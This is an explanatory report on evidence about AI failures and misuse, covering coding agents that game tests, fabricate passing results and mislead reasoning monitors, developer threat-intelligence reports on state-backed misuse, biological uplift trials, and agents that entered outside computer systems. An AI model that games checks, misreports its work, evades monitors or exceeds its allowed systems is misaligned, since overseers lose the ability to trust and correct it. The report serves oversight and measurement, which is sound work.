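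In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) tries to measure how common silent failures are across AI systems, using 36 incidents from verifiable public sources, including court documents, regulatory filings and company reports. Bajaj classes 19 of them (53 per cent) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and people learned of the problem from an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent. All five failures of evaluation systems were, but this follows from the definition, because in an evaluation failure the measuring system itself is broken.

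The 53 per cent is a rough indication at best. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, the margin of error would put the true figure anywhere from about 37 to 69 per cent. The sample is not random, because severe cases are more likely to reach a court or regulator and undiscovered failures cannot enter the dataset. Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second rater checked 20 of the 36, but only for the type of failure. The dataset also isn't specific to coding, and it includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999 and is not a language model.

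The definition of a silent incident is also inconsistent. Bajaj elsewhere says silent incidents come to light after weeks or months, but the median time to detection across all 36 incidents was 72 hours, which is hard to reconcile with more than half of them being silent. A user's complaint also counts as silent discovery, so an incident that the monitoring software missed can still be obvious to the customer. For coding assistants, the useful point is just that software which checks only for errors and slow responses will miss a program that runs smoothly but gives wrong answers.

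### Corrections and where they stop helping

Version control stores successive versions of the code, so programmers who know which change was bad can usually restore the earlier code in minutes. It doesn't cover a live database, a deleted machine or work that nobody had saved to it, and it can't reverse a payment that the faulty program has already made. Replit addressed part of this gap in response to the Lemkin case. Fortune reports that the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and developed a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code. Separating the databases is especially valuable because it prevents the loss, whereas a backup helps only if the user learns that it exists.

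Programmers also need a reason to suspect the new version before they restore an old one. Tests that the assistant can neither see nor edit can provide that reason. In the leap-year example, a single hidden test for 2028 would catch the gamed function, though only a test for a year such as 2100 would catch the honest mistake. Programmers can generate hidden tests by slightly changing any input that the code seems to single out, as *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, recommends.

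Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests added very little to their other methods for detecting test gaming, while a language model acting as judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases. Hidden tests also work only if the agent doesn't find them, and METR's experience with Sol shows that a capable agent may look for them.

Action logs, which record each command an agent ran and its output, are the best defence against fabricated actions. A simple program can compare the claim "all tests pass" with the log and raise an alert if no passing run appears, much as *FrogNano* does. This check is easy to run and doesn't require judging the code's quality. But it doesn't catch a test that ran and proved nothing. In OpenAI's case of the "verified" equation, a log could have shown a script producing the right number, but only someone who read the script would have seen that the number had been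 typed in.

Logs also need to include a model's reasoning, actions and final answer so that a monitor can read them together. OpenAI tested a monitor that could read only a model's reasoning, and on impossible coding tasks it missed more of Sol's deception than of GPT-5.5's. In the missed cases that OpenAI reviewed, Sol's reasoning often described the failure as temporary or even included a plan to disclose it, and only the final answer gave a false impression.

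The fault in that script would be visible in a diff, a list of the lines that a change adds or removes. *TestJack* lists patterns to look for, such as constants that match the expected answers, conditions that apply only to the tested inputs, and code that turns every error into the one the test expects. A reviewer should also ask why a change touches an existing test. This is probably the most reliable way for a person to catch a weakened test, but it takes attention, and the reviewers in He and colleagues' study were running out of it. Automated reviewers can read every line, though researchers have only begun to evaluate them. A diff also doesn't show what the agent did outside the code, such as deleting a machine.

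Developers can correct the behaviour itself by searching logs from many users and retraining the model. OpenAI found its examples by monitoring its own staff's use of Sol. METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI caught such overt misbehaviour, but it would not be reassured if a later model simply showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that ruling this out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which traditional testing before release doesn't provide.

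## What developers' reports on disrupted misuse show and miss

People who use a model to run scams or break into computers don't want to be discovered, and their victims seldom know that a model was involved. The developer may be the only one who can see the misuse, so much of the public evidence comes from threat intelligence reports, in which developers describe groups they have caught misusing their models. These reports are good evidence that particular kinds of misuse happen, but poor evidence of how much misuse there is, because they cannot include what the developer failed to catch.

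### How a developer makes a report

Many investigations start when software flags conversations for signs of prohibited use. Staff then examine some of the flagged conversations. HeadTopics' *OpenAI and Anthropic build election war rooms to fight AI disinformation* (2026) describes more than a dozen OpenAI staff working around the clock before the November 2026 US elections, examining flagged prompts for attempts to create false texts or images about the vote. Other leads come from outside the company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on the company's methods, lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside its own tools and enforcement staff.

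Investigators then work out which accounts belong together and, if they can, who runs them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small set of accounts that drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong company. Their users wrote prompts in the simplified characters of mainland China, kept mainland office hours and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. A payment card shared by several accounts would also link them. A few workers in a Cambodian romance scam identified themselves, for instance by asking ChatGPT for tax advice and giving their occupation as "scammer".

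The developer bans the accounts, adjusts its detection software and may warn victims, other companies and the authorities before publishing any report. A case reaches the public only if a flag or tip alerted the developer, an investigator pursued it, and the company chose to write about it.

### What the reports count

OpenAI published collections of case studies titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) in February, June and October 2025. After another collection in February 2026, it also published reports on single operations. In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* covered one about a scam centre in Cambodia, and three weeks later Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, covered another. Anyone who counted reports would see a surge that month, but the surge may only reflect a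 change in how OpenAI releases cases.

Anthropic's reports are also mostly case studies. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released in September, covers seven areas of harm, from fraud and influence operations to biological misuse. Anthropic warns that these are the most notable and novel cases it has found and "aren't typical misuse."

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) and its successors draw on a broader range of evidence. They combine what the group sees in Gemini with its own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for the affected organisations. Google can therefore learn about attacks in which the criminals used another company's model.

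| Company | Publication dates | What the reports count | What limits the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February, June and October 2025; February, August and October 2026 | Operations: ten cases in June 2025, and over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025 | Unit varies; in October 2026 OpenAI did not disclose the number of accounts |
| Anthropic | March, August and November 2025; June and September 2026 | Selected cases, plus 832 banned accounts in June 2026 | Anthropic picks striking or well-documented cases |
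| Google | January and November 2025; February, May and a later date in 2026 | Findings from Gemini, break-ins and research | The mixture does not give a rate for Gemini |

Microsoft also studies attacks from the defenders' side. In July 2026 its threat intelligence team described CaptiveCrunch, its name for a method of stealing data and delivering malware. Anthropic later reported that a Russian espionage group using this method had relied on Claude throughout its operations. The two companies' cases can't simply be added together, because Microsoft reported on the attack while Anthropic reported on how the model was used.

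Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) come closest to a statistic in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, which analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second. They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more users asking for help with live operations inside victims' networks. They chose these accounts from a larger number of banned ones because the records contained enough detail, so a change in which accounts left detailed records could also affect the percentage.

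### The GTG-1002 espionage case

Readers have to take much of the best-known case on trust. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, labelled GTG-1002, that the company judged with high confidence to be backed by the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published its account on 13 November.

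The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins, although CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by stating that the group breached at least 30. Anthropic did not say when the group started using Claude, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the misuse went undetected.

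Anthropic estimated from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. The estimate appears to exclude building the software that coordinated the attacks, which Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop was the hardest part and took a lot of human work. He estimated that the operation would have needed a team of about ten without the model. Claude also made things up, for instance by claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its statement that the model made thousands of requests per second to say that it made thousands in total, often several per second.

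Security researchers complained that they could check almost none of this. Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that let other organisations look for the same intruder in their own networks. He added that the methods were off-the-shelf and that existing tools could detect them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts this with the security firm Volexity, which had published such indicators a month earlier in a report on another group it believed was using AI. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, welcomed the disclosure but said that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had really speeded up. Her point concerns misuse uplift, the extra chance of success that a model gives a malicious user over existing tools.

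Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to make them public. This answers the charge that the report helped no defenders, but nobody outside those agreements can verify the claims. The lack of public indicators doesn't show that Anthropic invented the attack, which some critics suggested, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). It does mean that later accounts may repeat Anthropic's report without confirming it. In MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in an attack catalogue that defenders use widely, every line about the group's methods cites Anthropic's own report. Anthropic later changed its practice somewhat, and its September 2026 report included indicators for several groups.

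### What the developer cannot see

A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no logs with the developer. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore argue that incident reporting should cover everyone who deploys a model, not only the company that trained it. OpenAI learned about one such operation only by accident, because a user linked to Chinese law enforcement was using ChatGPT to edit progress reports on covert campaigns against critics of the government. The progress reports mentioned locally run models, at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state group could have avoided Anthropic's scrutiny by building its own system, and she concluded that GTG-1002 wanted to be noticed. If she is right, developers' reports are least likely to include the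 groups that most want secrecy.

When offenders divide work between tools, each provider sees only its own part of the operation, and that part may look harmless. In the same Chinese case, the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user later returned with progress reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Without those reports, OpenAI could have recorded the refusal as a success. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes a Russian influence group that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

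Requests can also look legitimate within a single provider's records. The GTG-1002 operators claimed to work for security firms and gave Claude tasks that seemed reasonable one at a time. Others stole real customers' API keys, the codes that connect a customer's software to the model. One criminal group used a stolen key for about three weeks, and a political activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The developer's records list activity on a stolen key under the key's owner, so an identity check on the customer would find nothing wrong.

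Every detection system also needs a threshold, because staff cannot investigate every faint suspicion. Anthropic says that it eventually detected the GTG-1002 campaign because the activity was sustained, which suggests that a shorter or slower campaign might have gone unnoticed. Guru and colleagues gave the group behind it their maximum risk score of 100. Yet the group used 30 recognised attack techniques, about the same as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones, so a system that looked only for unusually many techniques would have missed it.

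Some groups get caught because they are careless. In October 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation that had tricked schools in Peru into holding events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. Its operators generated some fake material with AI. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said this shortcut helped get them caught. If they had written the reports themselves, OpenAI would have had much less to find.

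Even when a developer finds an operation, the evidence about its results may come from the offenders. The Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find local incidents they could take credit for, and CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not corroborate all their claims. The Cambodian romance scammers appeared to be making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify their figures. No outside auditor verifies the reports as a whole. Matias and Zhang add that AI incident reporting has no standards, so two companies could describe the same evidence quite differently.

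Companies also have commercial reasons to publish some cases and withhold others. A report can advertise a company's vigilance and the power of its product. In the GTG-1002 report, Anthropic called Claude's abilities crucial for defence and urged security teams to experiment with AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. A report can also damage competitors. In the September report, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). A company may withhold a case to avoid embarrassment, protect its detection methods or keep regulators away. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, gives some companies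 an incentive to avoid reporting incidents.

These incentives are a reason for caution about reassuring patterns, though they do not make any particular report false. In the cases it published in September, Anthropic found only one misuse of its Fable and Mythos models, an attempt at illicit copying. Strong safeguards could explain this, as Anthropic believes, but it could also be that few attackers had access or that some misuse was too subtle for Anthropic to detect.

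### Why 50 cases fit almost any detection rate

Suppose a developer finds 50 malicious operations in a year and publishes all of them. If it detects a fraction d of all such operations, the true number is 50 ÷ d. The table shows that the same 50 cases could come from very different amounts of misuse.

| Detection rate | Published cases | Actual operations | Missed operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | about 56 | about 6 |
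| 5% | 50 | 1,000 | 950 |

A reader can't tell from the 50 case studies what share of operations the developer detects. If the developer publishes one in ten of the operations it finds, it has found 500. The true total is then about 556 if it detects 90% of operations, or 10,000 if it detects 5%.

A second year of reports does not solve the problem, because a rise to 100 cases could reflect either more misuse or better detection. Santoro describes the same missing denominator, but here the people responsible are also trying to avoid detection.

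Enforcement figures are much larger than the number of case studies, but they also leave out misuse that developers fail to detect. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week over attempts to copy its models. One campaign may use many accounts, so there may be fewer offenders behind them than accounts.

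### How independent samples could estimate the missed share

Someone could estimate the detection rate by collecting cases that came to light without the developer's help and checking how many the developer had already found. Suppose police investigations during the same year uncover 40 operations that used the developer's model. The developer should already know about 36 of them if its detection rate is 90 per cent, and about two if it is 5 per cent.

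If the developer knew about 10 of the 40, the estimated detection rate would be 25 per cent. Its own 50 cases would then imply about 200 operations in total, of which it had missed 150. Ecologists count animals with the same method, called capture-recapture. They mark some, release them, and see what share of a later catch is marked. With a sample of only 40, the 95 per cent interval for the detection rate runs from about 14 to 40 per cent, which puts the total between about 125 and 350. Even that interval would rule out both rates in the table.

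The method assumes that being on one list does not make an operation more likely to be on the other. The police and the developer may both be more likely to find large, conspicuous operations, which would make the developer look better at detection than it is. Tips between the two organizations would have the same effect, so investigators would need to record who found each case first.

Four kinds of sample could help, and each has different weaknesses:

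- Victims' reports can reveal operations that no AI company has noticed, including those that run on private models. But the victim rarely sees which tools the attacker used. In its own investigation, Volexity warned that no single piece of evidence could prove the use of a language model, and it had to rely on signs such as the attackers' nonsensical decisions.
- Police cases can be more informative if investigators seize a suspect's devices and find the chat histories. They over-represent people whom the police can reach, which excludes many state-backed groups and criminals abroad.
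- Seeded tests use a known number of harmless imitations of misuse. If authorised testers run 100 and the developer's staff, who don't know about them, catch 30, the detection rate is about 30 per cent for that kind of misuse. The result says little about methods that the testers did not think to imitate.
- Overlap between providers could show how often one company finds an operation that another has already found. The comparison works only for groups that used both companies' models, and it fails if the companies have already exchanged tips.

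A few outside reports already match cases that developers have reported. The FBI issued a public alert about the same scam that OpenAI described in February 2026, in which criminals posed as law firms and offered to recover money for people cheated by other scammers. CaptiveCrunch links Microsoft's investigation to Anthropic's in a similar way. Estimating a detection rate would also require counting the outside cases that the developer missed. No developer appears to have published such an estimate.

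### What a ban corrects

A ban stops an account from using one company's models. It can interrupt an operation that depends on them, and what the company learns may help its software detect the next group. But a ban does not recover stolen data. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had already handed its access to victims' systems to other teams, who could continue without Claude. Only the victims could shut those teams out, so notifying the victims may have mattered more than the ban.

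Influence operations also have lasting effects. The Iranian campaign that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 had placed nearly 100 articles under the names of invented journalists since July 2025. Banning the accounts did not remove the articles from the dozen or so outlets that published them, or correct what readers had come to believe.

Banned users may also return. The Russian group that wrote video prompts in 2025 was a repeat offender, and in the Cambodian case of August 2026 OpenAI closed accounts and also blocked new registrations. If a banned user moves to an open-weight model instead, the developer can no longer see what they do and may wrongly conclude that the operation has ended. If the offender was using a stolen key, the owner has to replace it and find out how it leaked, or the thief may steal the new one too.

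Developers can also ban innocent users. In November 2026 some ChatGPT users, including subscribers paying $200 a month, complained that OpenAI had closed their accounts without explanation, according to the Russian article *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026). They lost their saved conversations and notes, and one said that OpenAI had rejected an appeal in about a minute. VPN use was a suspected cause, though many people use VPNs for innocent reasons. OpenAI had not disclosed how many people were affected, and nobody outside the company knows how many of the bans were mistakes. A lower threshold for bans would probably catch more offenders, but without these figures outsiders cannot judge how many innocent users would also be banned.

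## Help towards biological weapons and the limits of waiting for evidence

Even a developer that caught every malicious user would not know how much its model had helped them. This matters less for scams, because victims lose money and some complain. The first visible harm from a biological weapon may be an outbreak that kills thousands of people. Earlier evidence is indirect, and researchers disagree about how much it shows.

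### What uplift is and why logs don't measure it

Misuse uplift can be written as the difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

If 3 in 100 people would complete a project using books and search engines, and 5 in 100 would complete it if they also used a model, the uplift is 2 percentage points. Researchers often report the ratio instead, which here is about 1.7.

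Most arguments are about the second term, how well a user would do without the model. In April 2026, biosecurity experts told The New York Times that chatbots had given them detailed answers about turning pathogens into weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Their reply amounts to claiming that a user would have done as well without the model. But Anthropic's own safety testers have pointed out that the internet is full of contradictory information, and that a website cannot help in real time when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong.

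As in the suicide cases, a developer can't tell from its logs what would have happened without the model, whether the user went on to do anything in a laboratory, or whether it worked. In one of the five biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used the weakest ones. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical, but it based this on the conversations and on what those models can generally do, not on the results of any experiment.

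Logs are also poor evidence of intent. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its cases meant harm, since the same research could lead to a vaccine. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, still called the findings "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet Biopreparat programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

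### The randomised laboratory trial

Measuring uplift requires people to attempt the same work with and without a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial to do this in a laboratory, run by Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. They worked without human guidance, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

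The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
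| Growing cells, participants who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |

The main comparison shows no benefit from the models, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

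The researchers therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models made participants 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes both a slight hindrance and a substantial benefit, though they put the probability of some benefit at 85.5 per cent. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that models probably had no large effect, but that there were signs of a modest one.

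The trial left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and some of its tasks were easier than their real equivalents. However, a determined attacker might practise with the models for much longer than the four hours of training participants received.

### Whether the result applies to newer models

How far the result extends to 2026 models depends on why the 2025 models helped so little. Participants may have lacked manual skill, which better text would not fix. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which supports this explanation. The models may also have given bad advice, which better models could avoid. Joe Torres, the trial's senior author at Active Site, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI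 tools could enable bioterrorism*.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, gives more weight to bad advice. In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method on a computer before starting the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having chosen the right materials, of whom only 12 (21 per cent) completed the task. The later analysis found that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench among people with a workable combination could have been as high as 41 per cent. Those people may also have been better at laboratory work, so correct advice might not have helped the others as much. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and cope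 better with poorly written questions.

Computer-based studies find much larger effects than the laboratory trial did. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6 per cent of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

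However, written tests are an uncertain guide to practical work. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post (2026) by a co-author of the laboratory trial. Participants in the trial could use o3 that summer, but still gained little. Tests have also become harder to interpret as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks.

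Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their result is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence about later models.

### What years without an attack can prove

The rule of three also applies to time. If attacks happen independently at a steady average rate of r a year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−rT), so the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/T. Three years without an attack are therefore compatible with an average of one a year. Lowering the bound to one a century would take 300 years without an attack. For a model that has been available for three months without an attack, the bound is about 12 attacks a year.

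The true rate is almost certainly far below one a year, because successful biological attacks were extremely rare before chatbots existed. A period without such attacks also rules out the claim that chatbots have already made them common, but it can't reveal a change in a rate that was low to begin with.

Suppose that attacks used to occur once every 50 years on average, and that models have doubled the rate to once every 25. The chance of three years without an attack would have been 94 per cent at the old rate and is 89 per cent at the new one, so three such years would barely help to distinguish between the two rates. If each attack killed a million people, the doubling would cause an average of 20,000 additional deaths a year, although most years would pass without any. These figures are invented, but the same problem applies to any harm that is both rare and enormous.

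### How developers decided without proof

In 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI tightened their safeguards without waiting for proof that their models were dangerous, because they could no longer rule out that the models could give novices meaningful help towards severe harm, Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI's safety policy defines "High" biological capability as the ability to give such help. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the product had reached this level.

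Anthropic used a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) describes tests that included expert questioning and trials of whether people could plan how to acquire a weapon. After these tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the third level, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. According to a later Anthropic risk report, these include real-time filters, monitoring of past conversations, access controls and protection against theft of the weights.

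By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's definitions, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, existing weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. It considered the catastrophic risk that remained with safeguards in place "very low but not negligible".

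Anthropic has been less certain about CB-2. In June 2026 it decided that Mythos 5 did not cross this threshold, but called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic later placed Claude Opus 5 in CB-1 but not CB-2.

The definition of CB-2 changed during this period. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, which summarises Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, reports that the old wording described help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, the model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but read literally, a model that made a competent team much faster without replacing its best specialist could meet the old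 description and not the new one.

Outsiders struggle to check these decisions. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, notes that the company depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Such evaluations are slow to repeat for each new model.

### The case against precaution

Some critics consider catastrophic uplift too speculative to justify restrictions. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened, and that people who want to commit one rarely have the necessary expertise and resources. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told The New York Times that current chatbots had a relatively limited net effect on the risk, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr. He was more concerned about future models designed specifically for biology.

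In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera argues that making a weapon requires every step in a long sequence to succeed. If seven steps each have a 50 per cent chance of working, the whole sequence succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. Models help mainly with research and planning, and most of the difficult steps are physical.

But small improvements can also multiply. If a model made one of the seven steps certain to succeed and didn't change the others, the overall chance would double, from 0.8 to 1.6 per cent. If it raised every step's chance of success from 50 to 70 per cent, the overall chance would increase about tenfold, to 8 per cent. The increase in risk therefore depends heavily on whether models help with laboratory work as well as planning.

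Hong and colleagues' trial gives little support for such a large effect. A 1.4-fold improvement on each of three independent tasks would multiply to about 2.7, but the researchers estimated an improvement of only 1.32-fold for the core sequence (95 per cent interval 0.69 to 2.35). Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and they consider inexperience a poor safeguard.

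Precaution also hinders legitimate scientists. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes an ordinary research question about preparing clinical samples that Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered it. SFist reports that some scientists also fear tighter limits could slow drug discovery. Anthropic concedes that a filter cannot separate helpful from harmful research in highly technical areas, because the requests look the same. It proposes to offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users.

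The critics are probably right that attacks will remain rare, and the trial supports their view of mid-2025 models. Waiting is still a poor way to find out about later models, because years of it would reveal little unless an attack occurred. The harm from refusals is easier to correct, because researchers notice a refusal immediately and complain, and a developer can loosen the filter within days. Lost research is less visible, and delaying a treatment can also kill people, so these harms are a good reason to keep filters narrow and give known scientists wider access.

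### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer can loosen or tighten the filter on a hosted model because the model runs on computers the developer controls. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy the file, run it offline and pass it on. Removing the file from the original website only stops new downloads there. The developer can publish a safer version, but can't make anyone install it, and can't ban users it doesn't know about. Someone who stole the weights of a hosted model could run and share them in the same way.

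Developers can build some protection into a model's weights before release. For example, they can leave data on dangerous pathogens out of the training material. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that such measures slow or deter attackers but do not block them, and that language models can help to undo the measures.

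The danger of a published model can also grow after release. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general-purpose models combined with specialised biology software may have abilities that are not apparent when testers examine either one alone. A developer that hosts its model can block such a combination once someone discovers it, but can't do so if the weights are public.

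Publishing a model's weights also permanently changes the baseline for measuring uplift, because the model becomes one of the tools already available. In the bede.im comparison, a molecular biologist gave the best answers from two open-weight models 85 per cent, against 75 per cent for Opus 5. The comparison used one harmless question and one judge, so it is weak evidence about dangerous work. But where open-weight models are equally good, restricting a hosted one achieves less. A hosted model could then appear to add almost no uplift even though attackers had become more capable overall.

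### Signals that come before an attack

The earliest signal is an attempt to get help from a hosted model. Such attempts can show who is interested and which requests get past the filters. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Counting such efforts is a poor way to predict attacks because the great majority of biological questions come from people who will never attempt an attack.

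A fall in suspicious requests may also just mean that users have moved to another model. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists access to Claude in countries where the company does not offer it. The operator returned within days and began using more permissive models for the biology questions that Claude would refuse. The platform's software included a test that failed if one of these questions reached Claude.

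Laboratory trials predict more, because they measure what people can do rather than what they ask. The trials cannot show how many people would want to use that ability, or whether those people could complete the stages that no ethical trial would include. Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. Reanalysing old conversations, as Rodriguez and colleagues did, is a faster way to check whether a new model still gives the bad advice that held novices back. If the advice had improved markedly, that would be a good reason to run another trial before relying on the old result.

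A suspicious order for materials is stronger evidence than a suspicious question to a model because it is closer to an actual attempt. Suppliers can screen orders whichever model the customer used, including a private copy of an open-weight one. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. However, most customers are legitimate, and each supplier sees only its own orders. Screening based on known sequences also works less well on new designs, a weakness that *When (DNA) Signatures Aren't Enough* (2026) discusses. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, therefore treat screening as one layer of protection alongside restricted access, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports.

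## AI agents that entered outside computer systems in 2026

AI agents have already broken into computer systems, whereas nobody has yet had to investigate a biological attack planned with AI. In several of the 2026 break-ins, no person chose the victim. The agents were working on tasks that developers or testers had set, such as security exercises and practice forms, and went beyond the systems they should have used.

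The table lists the main cases in order of the first event. A dash marks a detail that is not established.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Public disclosure | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google: Gemini agent | May | – | Confirmed in September | – |
| Anthropic: 20 US visa forms | May and August | Late September | 9 October | Anthropic |
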